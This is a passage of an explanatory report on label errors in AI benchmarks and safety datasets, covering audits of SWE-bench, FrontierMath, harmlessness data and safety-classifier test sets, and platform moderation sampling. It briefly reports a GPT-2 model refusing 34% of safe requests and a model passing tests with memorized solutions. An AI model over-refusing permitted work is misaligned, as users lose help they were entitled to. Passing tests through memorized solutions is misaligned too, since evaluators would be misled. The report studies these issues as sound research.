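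The audit found flaws in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those it examined and about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The higher figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audited problems were the ones most likely to have faults. The other 362 are probably in better condition, since tests that reject correct solutions would usually have made o3 fail. But a model can pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that the model's training data included some of the benchmark's solutions. Tests may also be too lenient and accept wrong solutions, and an audit of a model's failures would tend to miss these errors.

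Checking a random sample of the other 362 problems would help settle the question. If engineers checked 100 and found no flaws, the overall share of flawed problems would probably be between 16% and 19%.

The benchmark had these flaws even though three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems in 2024, and OpenAI had kept 500 that seemed sound. After the new audit, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

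FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written and checked by experts, also contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but waited for a human review before publishing new scores. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version released in June, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is more than the share flagged in May, although the earlier figure counted only fatal errors.

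## An automated audit of eleven harmlessness datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used a tool called Docta to look for label errors in data for training harmless language models. Docta flags suspect labels without training a classifier on them. Its method is related to the one Northcutt and colleagues used on photographs, reviews and sound clips, none of which had harmfulness labels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that Docta found and fixed an average of 6.16% label errors in 11 datasets, but they say in the caption of their results table that people had not fully verified the errors.

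The 11 datasets come from five sources:

- Civil Comments is Jigsaw's collection of online comments, which raters judged on seven dimensions, such as toxicity and threats. The audit treats each dimension as a separate dataset. A comment counted as toxic if about 30% of its raters said so.
- BeaverTails, from Peking University, has more than 300,000 questions with answers and a safe or unsafe label for each exchange.
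- SafeRLHF, from the same university, has two answers to each question and a safety label for each answer.
- Anthropic Harmless, from the AI company Anthropic, has more than 42,000 pairs of conversations. The label says which conversation in the pair is less harmful.
- Anthropic Red-Team has about 40,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, with a harmfulness score on five levels. The audit counted the lowest two levels as harmless.

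### Neighbors as extra raters

Docta assumes that similar texts have the same true label. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the tool finds the two nearest neighbors of each text. If all three have the same true label, their recorded labels work like three raters' verdicts on one text. This is the Dawid-Skene model with three raters who all have the same miss rate $m$ and false-flag rate $f$. With $\pi$ for prevalence, the model predicts three shares that anyone can count in the data:

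$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{text labeled harmful}) &= \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f \\
P(\text{text and one neighbor}) &= \pi(1-m)^2 + (1-\pi)f^2 \\
P(\text{text and both neighbors}) &= \pi(1-m)^3 + (1-\pi)f^3
\end{aligned}$$

Three equations are enough to solve for three unknowns. For example, if the shares are 12.5%, 6.6% and 5.1%, then the prevalence is 10%, the miss rate is 20% and the false-flag rate is 5%.

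Docta then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how many labels to flag. In a dataset of 1,000 texts, these rates imply that 45 of the 125 "harmful" labels and 20 of the 875 "harmless" labels are wrong. Docta ranks the texts in each group by how well their label matches their neighbors' labels, flags the 45 worst matches in the "harmful" group and the 20 worst in the "harmless" group, and switches those labels.

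The assumption fails when similar texts deserve different labels. Two answers to a question about hacking an online shop may share most of their words even though one gives instructions and the other refuses. Docta would treat their different labels as evidence of error.

This can lead Docta to report many errors in data that has none. Suppose that every label is correct and that a fifth of the comments concern a heated topic. Half of the comments on that topic are toxic, all other comments are harmless, and the toxic and harmless comments on the topic are mixed together. The three shares would be 10%, 5% and 2.5%, so Docta would estimate a miss rate of 50% and flag a ninth of the "harmless" labels, all of them correct. Docta can also miss real errors. If raters have labeled every veiled threat harmless, neighboring threats all have the same label, and Docta, like confident learning, detects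 no errors.

### What the tool flagged

The table shows the share of labels that Docta flagged in each dataset, next to the error rates it estimated before any cleaning.

| Dataset | Flagged | Estimated false-flag rate | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: toxicity | 4.82% | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Civil Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40% | 26.5% | 35.7% |
| Civil Comments: obscene | 2.22% | 36.9% | 27.4% |
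| Civil Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35% | 34.1% | 12.7% |
| Civil Comments: identity attack | 5.74% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Civil Comments: insult | 4.39% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Civil Comments: threat | 3.95% | 32.9% | 18.4% |
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% |

The average of 6.16% gives each row equal weight, so the Civil Comments data counts seven times.

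Some of the flags are plainly right, such as the one on a BeaverTails label that marked the answer "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books" as unsafe. Others are doubtful, even among the examples Zhu and colleagues chose to print. Docta changed the label on an answer about vaccines and autism from unsafe to safe, although the answer blames mercury and formaldehyde in vaccines before stating that there is no proof of a causal link.

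The estimated error rates are much higher than the shares of labels that Docta flagged. For toxicity, a false-flag rate of 29.7% and a miss rate of 22.7% mean that between 23% and 30% of all labels are wrong, however common toxicity is. Under its own rule, Docta should have flagged about that share, but it flagged 4.82%. Zhu and colleagues take the errors that remain after cleaning as a sign that the tool is cautious.

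The toxicity estimates have a more basic problem, which is that they contradict the data. With a false-flag rate of 29.7%, raters would have labeled at least 29.7% of the comments toxic even if none of them were. According to the paper's appendix, only 14% of the comments have that label. Putting these numbers into the usual formula for prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.14 - 0.297}{1 - 0.227 - 0.297} \approx -33\%$$

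and a prevalence can't be negative. The other six dimensions probably have the same problem, since harmless labels outnumber harmful ones by about ten to one in this data. The estimation may not have converged, or it may have used a sample with a different mix of comments. Either way, the toxicity matrix can't be a correct description of these labels. The estimates for the four conversation datasets don't contradict the data in this way, because their labels are more evenly balanced.

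### The check on 2,000 comments

Zhu and colleagues also had in-house annotators recheck the toxicity labels of 2,000 comments, half sampled at random from the flagged comments and half from the rest.

| | Checked | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 415 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 189 |

The paper concludes that the tool detects 68.71% of the errors people find, which is 415 out of 604. But this is only true of a sample in which half the comments are flagged. In the full dataset, fewer than one comment in 20 is. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

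$$0.0482 \times 41.5\% + 0.9518 \times 18.9\% = 2.0\% + 18.0\% = 20\%$$

So about 20% of the toxicity labels are wrong by these annotators' standard, and Docta flagged only about a tenth of the errors. Flagged labels were 2.2 times as likely to be wrong as the others, which is similar to the result for ImageNet.

More than half of the flags were wrong. Docta changed the label from harmless to toxic for 903 of the 1,000 flagged comments, and the annotators agreed with only 38% of those changes. They agreed with 75% of the 97 changes in the other direction. Accepting every correction would therefore have introduced 585 errors for every 415 it removed.

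Another check gave a much more favorable result. An annotator read explanations from two versions of ChatGPT and then chose the true label for about 200 random texts from each of three datasets. Judged by these labels, cleaning reduced the error rate from 9.0% to 4.7% for toxicity, from 10.7% to 4.1% for BeaverTails and from 8.5% to 3.4% for SafeRLHF. However, only about ten of the 200 toxicity comments would have been flagged, so nearly all of those flags would have to be right to produce such an improvement. The annotator may also have deferred to ChatGPT.

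There are now four very different figures for the same toxicity labels:

| Basis | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|
| Docta's estimated error rates | 23% to 30% |
| Docta's flags | 4.8% |
| About 200 random comments, with ChatGPT's explanations | 9% |
| 2,000 comments, weighted | 20% |

The 95% intervals for the two human checks, about 6% to 14% and about 18% to 22%, don't overlap, so sampling error can't explain the gap and the annotators must have applied different standards. The weighted figure comes from the better sample, but it is an error rate only if the in-house annotators understood toxicity as it was meant in the original question. Some of their disagreements with the labels may be over comments that also divided the original raters.

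The check on 2,000 comments also can't provide a miss rate, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 189 errors among unflagged comments were toxic comments labeled harmless. Without that count, the check can't confirm the paper's claim that Docta saves about 90% of the human work of finding such comments. For that estimate, the paper assumes that 3% of all comments are toxic but labeled harmless. If half of the 189 errors were of that kind, the true share would be nearly 11%. People reading "harmless" comments at random would then find the toxic ones much faster, and Docta would save about two thirds of the work.

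Zhu and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the corrected labels score higher, which they offer as further evidence that the corrections work. The F1 of BERT, a small language model, rose from 47% to 54% on the rechecked comments. But F1 doesn't count harmless comments correctly labeled as harmless, so a classifier can sometimes raise its score by calling more comments toxic. On the 1,000 flagged comments, the original labels were right 585 times and Docta's 415 times, yet the original labels have an F1 of 10% and Docta's have 54%.

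### Errors created by splitting pairs

The audit flagged 15.11% of the Anthropic Harmless data, the highest share among the eleven datasets. Anthropic's raters had only compared pairs of conversations, so Zhu and colleagues created individual labels by marking the less harmful conversation in each pair harmless and the other harmful. If both conversations were harmful or both were harmless, one of them got the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the pairs this way caused most of the noise.

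After the split, Docta estimated a miss rate of 50.2% and a false-flag rate of 49.8%, which would mean the labels carry almost no information. This estimate isn't reliable either. Most pairs differ only in the model's last response, so a conversation's nearest neighbor will often be the other conversation from its pair, which always has the opposite label. Docta's equations don't allow neighbors to agree less often than chance, so when they do, the closest fit is labels that carry no information. Docta would reach this result even if every label were correct.

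Classifiers did perform poorly on the split labels, though, with two reaching accuracies of 49.7% and 50.3%. When Zhu and colleagues kept the pairs together and asked which conversation was more harmful, Docta flagged 5.4% of the pairs. In one flagged pair, a user wants to spy on Airbnb guests with cameras. The raters had judged the reply "Wouldn't that be illegal and immoral?" more harmful than one suggesting that the user check whether this required police permission. Many other pairs are harder to judge, because both answers may be about equally harmful or equally harmless.

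The audit also introduced errors into the Red-Team data, which had the second-highest share of flagged labels. Zhu and colleagues split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. As a result, an exchange in which the user asks for help with a plan and the model asks what kind of help was labeled "harmful". Docta correctly flagged that label, but the original raters had not made the mistake. SafeRLHF avoided this problem because each of its answers already had its own safety label. Without the two Anthropic datasets, the average share of flagged labels is 4.5%.

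### Reading the "harmless" conversations

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) measured how often the preferred conversation in Anthropic's harmless data is harmful. Crowd workers had created the data by trying to elicit harmful responses and picking the more harmful of two, without being given a definition of harm. The researchers read 400 of the preferred conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 (4,200 conversations) by hand.

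| Category | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Failed to understand, repeated the question or produced nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gave the harmful answer or expressed harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

The 43.7% become label errors only when someone treats "less harmful" as "harmless". The crowd workers may well have picked the better of two bad answers. If a preferred conversation is harmful and the worker chose correctly, the rejected one is harmful too. Splitting the pairs would then make at least 22% of the resulting labels wrong, compared with the 15.11% that Docta flagged. Pairs of two harmless conversations would add more errors, and there are probably quite a few such pairs, since some workers asked innocent questions, such as whether time only flows forward.

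With 4,200 conversations, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way. The judgments are less certain, because the researchers did the sorting and only one of them read each conversation. They sorted another 400 twice and obtained a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Given the sizes of the categories, this means two readers agreed on roughly 70% of conversations. The totals hardly changed, with 162 harmful conversations in one count and 170 in the other, though the second set of published counts adds up to 413 instead of 400.

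The unhelpful conversations are harmless, so their labels are correct even after a split, but they may still teach a model to be unhelpful. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on Anthropic's full dataset, which combines the harmless data with a larger set of helpful conversations. The model refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. About 20% of its answers contained the word "sorry", often in a statement that it did not understand. When they trained it on the helpful conversations alone, it almost never refused.

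### Later checks of the same data

Researchers were still finding the confusion between "less harmful" and "harmless" in 2026. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) wanted pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the answers in 43,452 pairs from SafeRLHF and 49,388 from Anthropic. It labeled 82.2% of the preferred SafeRLHF answers unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected Anthropic answers safe.

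Kumar and colleagues describe the SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted", but an unsafe answer can still be the safer of the two. Their Anthropic figure is hard to compare with the 43.7% from the manual audit because it concerns the rejected answers, and their pairs seem to include the helpful conversations, in which workers rejected answers for being less useful. Both of their percentages come from one model applying the researchers' own policy.

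Disagreement between labelers is evidence of labeling errors in BeaverTails. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety classifiers to new policies, cites 81.68% agreement between the dataset's original raters. If each exchange had one right label and raters erred independently, each would be wrong about 10% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of a BeaverTails sample, which implies an error rate of 5% to 11% per model under the same assumptions. These figures are close to the 10.7% error rate that Zhu and colleagues found by checking about 200 exchanges. However, some of the disagreement is about policy. BeaverTails counts a harmful question with a safe answer as safe, while many other safety policies also consider the user's intent.

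## Relabeling the test sets of safety classifiers

Wrong labels in a test set matter more as classifiers improve. Several open safety classifiers now reach an average F1 of around 90% on the standard tests, so a few wrong labels in every hundred can account for much of the remaining error. In 2025 and 2026, several teams relabeled well-known safety data. One team changed about a fifth of the labels, and another attributed half of its classifier's apparent errors to bad labels. These figures are hard to compare because the teams chose different items, followed different guidelines and gave their raters different information.

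### Difficult prompts from WildGuardMix

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix. Many of these are adversarial, meaning that the user hides the purpose of a request behind a pretext such as a story or a role. To find difficult cases for teaching classifiers to recognize a user's intent, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the dataset's English training prompts and applied them to the rest. They kept the prompts that the three classifiers rated, on average, as 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. About 70% of those were adversarial.

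Six university students labeled 1,275 prompts using WildGuardMix's harm categories. They saw only the prompt, not the original label or one another's answers. They chose one of four labels, from "Completely Safe" to "Completely Harmful", which the researchers later reduced to safe and harmful. The students could set aside prompts that were nonsensical or too ambiguous, which is the main reason 11% of their 1,946 labels are missing from the results.

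The students' labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of prompts. The students changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. These are shares of all prompts, since the three figures add up to 100%, though the paper's wording could be read as saying that 15.2% of the "safe" labels changed. If half the prompts were originally labeled safe, about 30% of the "safe" labels changed. The change from safe to harmful was more common for adversarial prompts (18.7%) than for the others (7.0%).

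The original labels were not necessarily wrong in all these cases, because the students made mistakes too. At least two students labeled each of 225 prompts, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If they used the two labels about equally often, they agreed with one another roughly 78% of the time, not much more than they agreed with the original labels. Suppose that every prompt has one right label and that all errors are independent. Each student would then be wrong about 13% of the time, and the error rate $e$ of the original labels follows from

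$$0.275 = e + 0.13 - 2 \times 0.13 \times e$$

This gives an error rate of about 20%, but only for prompts that classifiers found difficult, so the rate for the whole dataset is probably lower. The prompts also came from the training part of WildGuardMix, so the result doesn't provide an error rate for WildGuardTest, the part that developers use to compare classifiers.

Ferrao and colleagues offer some evidence that the new labels are better. When they trained a classifier on the students' labels instead of the original ones for the same prompts, its average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811. But the confidence intervals they report for two similar classifiers are each about 0.023 wide, so the gain could be due to chance.

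### Errors judged by a classifier's developers

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two safety classifiers from Astroware AI, which tested them on seven public test sets. The developers relabeled only prompts where a classifier had contradicted the recorded label. They reviewed 1,420 of these apparent errors from two rounds of testing and judged 731 to be mislabeled prompts, 648 real errors and 41 unclear. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. These percentages imply they reviewed around 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms, though prompts that appeared in both rounds may count twice.

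The developers don't state who judged the prompts, whether the judges were people or language models, or whether they worked blind. Hiding the classifier's predictions would not have been enough to blind them, because anyone who sees a prompt's recorded label and knows that the prediction differs from the label for every prompt on the list can work out the prediction.

The guideline was the HaloGuard developers' "constitution", a detailed policy they had also used to generate much of the classifier's training data. It differs from the rules used to label the test sets. For example, it covers requests for harmful help, so a prompt that only insults the chatbot does not count as harmful. ToxicChat, one of the seven test sets, has separate tags for toxicity and for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) also uses ToxicChat and counts a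 prompt as harmful if it has either tag. An insult that a rater correctly tagged as toxic would therefore count as mislabeled under HaloGuard's constitution.

Borderline labels cause similar problems. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* counts every "needs caution" label in the Aegis test set as harmful, as a conservative choice. Another team could reasonably count them as safe, and neither choice would mean the original rater was wrong.

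HaloGuard's developers think most mislabels go in one direction because annotators tend to be cautious and mark borderline prompts as harmful. But a constitution that defines harm more narrowly than the tests' guidelines would produce the same pattern even if the annotators had followed those guidelines perfectly. Some of the published examples look like differences in policy. The developers consider requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and for a stand-up routine about women safe. Ferrao and colleagues' students gave similar requests the opposite verdicts, labeling a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "Completely Harmful" and one for a comedy sketch about refugees "Uncertain Harmful".

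With the mislabels corrected, the smaller classifier's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-flag rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. These figures are difficult to reproduce. In one of the two rounds, the reviewers covered 74% of the misses. If 77% of those were mislabels, correcting them would lower the miss rate to about 4.3%. The developers attribute the lower false-flag rate almost entirely to relabeling, which added safe prompts. That would require about five harmful prompts for every safe one, but ToxicChat has nearly seven safe prompts for every harmful one. Averaging the rates of seven very different test sets may explain part of the difference between the reported and calculated figures.

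In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) relabeled whole datasets instead of only the disagreements. They gave 48,218 texts to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and checked samples of the changes it proposed. Gemini proposed changing 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from "Failed" to "Passed" and 341 in the other direction. They argue that many of the original labels were based on keywords and ignored context, which would explain the imbalance. However, 48,218 is the size of their training and test sets combined, and they trained their classifier on Gemini's explanations. The classifier's test score therefore partly measures how well it learned to reproduce Gemini's labels.

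### The bias of correcting only disagreements

HaloGuard's developers describe their corrected scores as conservative because they still counted unclear and unreviewed cases as errors. But they did not review any label that the classifier agreed with, and some of those labels may be wrong too. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabeled, and a classifier disagrees with 120 labels. Reviewing only those 120 would miss any mislabeled items among the other 880.

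| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier agrees with label | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| Classifier disagrees with label | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The classifier matches 880 labels, so its measured accuracy is 88%. Its true accuracy is 94%, because it is right about the 860 items in the first row and the 80 in the second. If reviewers examine the 120 disagreements and correct the 80 wrong labels, the classifier matches 960 labels and its measured accuracy rises to 96%. The other 20 wrong labels remain in the test set, where the classifier's matching errors still count as correct answers.

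In general, let $w$ be the share of items with a wrong label that the classifier contradicts, and $h$ the share with a wrong label that it repeats. With only two possible labels and reviewers who make no mistakes,

$$\text{measured accuracy before correction} = \text{true accuracy} - w + h$$

$$\text{measured accuracy after correction} = \text{true accuracy} + h$$

The corrected score can therefore never be too low. In the example, it is two points too high, which is closer to the truth than the original score, which was six points too low. But reviewing more disagreements can't remove the remaining two-point error, and the reviewers can't tell how large $h$ is.

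The hidden errors could include the most dangerous ones. If a harmful prompt is labeled "safe" and the classifier also calls it safe, the test counts a miss as a correct answer. The students changed more labels from safe to harmful than from harmful to safe, which suggests that some harmful prompts are labeled safe, at least among difficult prompts. HaloGuard's corrected miss rate doesn't include any misses of this kind.

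Selective correction also distorts comparisons between classifiers. Suppose a rival has the same true accuracy of 94% but makes its 60 errors on other items, all of which are correctly labeled after the correction. The test counts those 60 errors against it, along with the 20 items that are still mislabeled, which it classifies correctly. Its measured accuracy is therefore 92%, four points below that of the first classifier, although the two are equally accurate. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives corrected scores only for its own two classifiers, so these are not comparable with competitors' uncorrected scores. *GLiGuard* reports its main results on the test sets' existing labels. Those scores are affected by the original label errors, but not by selective correction that favors the developers' own classifier.

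Reviewers who know the classifier's verdict can add a further bias. If they accept that verdict on ten of the 40 disagreements where the label was right, they will add ten errors to the labels and raise the measured accuracy to 97%.

### Agreement among language models

Another way to save labor is to accept labels when several language models agree and have people decide the rest. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* to build GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets, including WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They relabeled every sample under a new list of 15 harm categories. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) judged whether each sample was safe and, if not, which categories it belonged to. The team accepted the label if all three gave exactly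 the same answer, which happened for 20,133 samples. People labeled the other 12,327.

The annotators were professionals who had passed a qualifying exam. The researchers reviewed a first batch of 200 conversations themselves, and random samples of new work were checked daily. People labeled only 38% of GuardZoo, though Mo and colleagues describe it as "human-annotated". The paper and its appendix don't report how many labels differ from those in the original datasets, how often the annotators agreed with one another, or whether anyone checked the labels on which the models agreed.

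Using models from three companies should reduce the effect of any one company's training choices. But, as in Redwood's test set, a mistake that every labeler makes goes uncorrected. The rule is also less strict for "safe" labels, because the models must name the same categories only when they all label a sample unsafe. A harmful sample that all three label safe therefore enters the collection as safe.

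The number of such samples depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Suppose that each model misses 10% of GuardZoo's roughly 16,400 harmful samples:

| How the misses overlap | Missed by all three | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| The models err independently | 0.1% | about 16 |
| A fifth of the samples are well disguised, and each model independently misses half of those | 2.5% | about 410 |
| All three miss the same samples | 10% | about 1,640 |

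Some overlap in the three models' errors seems very likely. A fictional frame or a claim to be doing research could mislead all three in the same way. They may also have learned some of the original labels' errors, since the nine source datasets are public. In related work, Ferrao and colleagues retrained a classifier with three methods, and about 30% of its original errors remained with all three. Disguised harmful requests and requests with both harmful and legitimate uses were prominent among them. Two of the new versions started from the original classifier and the third from its underlying model, so their errors probably overlap more than those of models from different companies.

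Disagreement between models still helps find difficult samples, but agreement can't replace an audit unless someone has measured how often the models are wrong when they agree.

### A blind protocol

The relabeling efforts differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Relabeling | Items | Who relabeled | Hidden from them | Guideline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues | 1,275 prompts that classifiers found difficult | Six students | Original label and other raters' answers | WildGuardMix's harm categories | 27.5% changed |
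| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 1,420 apparent errors of its classifiers | Not stated | Not stated | Developers' own constitution | 51.5% judged mislabeled |
| Mo and colleagues | 32,460 samples from nine datasets | Three language models, with people for 12,327 samples | Not stated | New list of 15 categories | Changes not reported |
| Avinash and colleagues | 48,218 texts | One language model, with samples checked by the researchers | Not stated | Their own four categories | 20.9% disputed |

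A team that wants to know how accurate its classifier really is can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Settle the guideline before looking at any results, including how to count borderline labels. To measure label error, use the test set's own guideline. If the developers prefer a different policy, they can relabel the items under that policy too, but they should report those changes separately, as differences in policy.
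2. Select items from both groups, those where the classifier agrees with the label and those where it disagrees. Choose them at random within each group and record what share of the group was chosen.
3. Remove the labels, the predictions and the names of the source datasets, then shuffle the items so that raters can't tell which group an item came from.
4. Have at least two people who did not work on the classifier label each item independently. Let them mark items that the guideline doesn't settle.
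5. Send their disagreements to a third person, who also doesn't see the original label or the prediction.
6. Only then compare the new labels with the old ones, weight each group by its real size, and rescore every classifier in the comparison in the same way.

In the example with 1,000 items, the team could relabel all 120 disagreements and a random 200 of the 880 agreements. Relabeling the disagreements would reveal the 80 wrong labels. If the raters also find five wrong labels among the 200 agreements, this suggests about 22 among all 880, so the estimated accuracy is 96% minus 2.2 points, or 93.8%. The 95% interval runs from about 91% to 95%, counting only sampling uncertainty.

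The team would relabel 320 items instead of 1,000. A random sample of 320 from the whole test set would also give an unbiased estimate, but its interval would be somewhat wider, at about 91% to 96%. Concentrating on disagreements is therefore reasonable, as long as the team also relabels a random sample of the agreements. Northcutt and colleagues needed such a sample to discover that most of ImageNet's label problems were among labels their algorithm had not flagged.

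Blinding doesn't correct mistakes that both raters make, so a cleverly disguised prompt may still keep its wrong label.

### When money is short

A team that lacks the resources to review a sample of the agreements may still have good reason to review the disagreements. In the example, two thirds of the disagreements involved a wrong label, compared with about 2% of the agreements. To find 80 errors, reviewers would have to read about 800 items chosen at random, but only 120 disagreements.

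Finding errors quickly is enough for some purposes. HaloGuard's developers wanted to know which apparent failures were worth fixing, since retraining a classifier to match wrong labels would waste effort and could make it worse. Selective review also suits a team that wants to repair a dataset and doesn't need to know how many errors remain. A team that publishes a corrected score should present it as an upper limit. In the example, the team could claim only that the classifier's accuracy on these items is at most 96%, assuming that the reviewers were right.

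Selective review finds more wrong labels if it also covers the items where other classifiers disagree with the label. In the earlier example, the rival classifier contradicted the 20 wrong labels that the first one repeated, so reviewing the disagreements of both would have uncovered all 100. Real classifiers share more errors than these two, especially if they were trained on the same data, so it helps to choose ones built in different ways.

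Many test sets are small enough to relabel completely, though. The students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about what the user wanted. At that speed, labeling the 2,853 prompts in the ToxicChat test set twice would take about 90 hours. Experts would cost more and might work more slowly, but relabeling would still cost little compared with building a safety classifier.

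For larger collections, checking even a modest sample is much better than checking none. For *PatchBench* (2026), three people checked 202 judgments by the classifier WildGuard about whether a model's answer was a refusal. The sample covered different models, methods and kinds of prompt and was not limited to suspected errors. WildGuard agreed with the majority on 92.6% of the judgments, with a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 95%. This result is for refusals, which may be easier to recognize than harm.

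A similar check of GuardZoo could start with 500 of the 20,133 samples on which the models agreed. At the students' speed, one rater would need about eight hours, though long conversations would take more time than single prompts. If the rater found five wrong labels, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.3%, or about 90 to 470 wrong labels among the 20,133.

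## How online platforms sample their own moderation decisions

Social media companies can draw a random sample from everything their users see instead of relying on a test set assembled by someone else. Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Google (YouTube) use such samples to estimate how much harmful content gets past their moderation. But in late 2024, only about one in 1,200 YouTube views was of a video that broke the rules. When violations are that rare, the estimate can change a great deal if reviewers mislabel even a very small fraction of the sample.

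### Counting views instead of posts

Meta defines prevalence as the share of all views that go to content violating its rules. The earlier examples counted each text once, but here a post that 1,000 people see counts 1,000 times. To estimate this share, Meta samples views, has people label the content as violating or not, and calculates the violating percentage. The measure covers parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but leaves out private messages.

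Counting views makes sense if harm is proportional to the size of the audience, as Meta assumes. That assumption seems reasonable for nudity or insults, but less convincing for attack instructions, which could do enormous damage even if only one person reads them.

For some kinds of violation, Meta uses stratified sampling, dividing views into categories and sampling more heavily where violations are more likely. If violations were more common in Facebook's Groups than in its main feed, for instance, Meta would sample more views from Groups. It publishes the resulting estimate as a 95% confidence interval, such as 0.07% to 0.08%.

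According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two people review every sampled item, and if they disagree, a third decides. In its online explanation, Meta says only that two people "may" review a sample.

### YouTube's five strata

Google's violative view rate is the share of YouTube views that go to videos YouTube should have removed under its rules, not counting spam or livestreams. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube calculates the rate. Barnett is a statistician at MIT, and Google paid for his review.

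A classifier first gives each video a risk score. YouTube sorts views into four strata by score and puts videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, in a fifth. Every day it draws a random sample of views from each stratum, and a trained person judges each sampled video. If $W_h$ is a stratum's share of all views and $r_h$ the share of its sampled views judged violating, the overall estimate is

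$$r = \sum_h W_h r_h$$

The weights prevent the extra sampling of risky videos from inflating the estimate. Barnett illustrates the method with invented figures that resemble YouTube's. The last column follows from his numbers.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violating | Views sampled per day | Violations expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
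| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 24.4 |

Under a standard rule, each stratum's sample size is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$. Strata that are larger or have higher violation rates get more of the sample. A high-risk view is about ten times as likely to be sampled as one from the lowest-risk stratum. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days.

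In this example, the standard deviation of a day's estimate is 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views instead of 4,000 to be as precise. The margin of error for a 91-day quarter is about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that Google published for early 2021.

According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the interval for the violative view rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. Barnett gives the rate as about 0.01% in his conclusion, but this must be a slip, since his table shows 0.18% for early 2021.

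### Upper limits for terrorism

Some violations are so rare that Meta's samples contain too few to estimate their prevalence. According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019), the company sometimes found none, so it published only an upper limit of 0.04% for each of its most severe categories, including terrorist propaganda and the sexual exploitation of children. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) gave "less than 0.05%" for terrorist propaganda. For the last quarter of 2021, Meta reported "at most" 0.05% on Facebook and 0.06% on Instagram.

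These figures don't show that terrorist propaganda became more common, and Meta warns that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point may mean nothing. An upper limit depends heavily on the size of the sample. If reviewers found no violations in a simple random sample of about 6,000 views, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below 0.05%, but the true share could be a thousand times lower than that. Facebook's upper limits for terrorist propaganda and for content about suicide and self-injury were both 0.05% in late 2021, but the two may not have been equally common.

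The limit is also valid only if reviewers recognize every violation in the sample. If they miss half of the terrorist posts, a limit of 0.05% should be 0.10%. Even 0.05% could still mean up to 500,000 views of terrorist propaganda in every billion views.

### Posts removed by mistake

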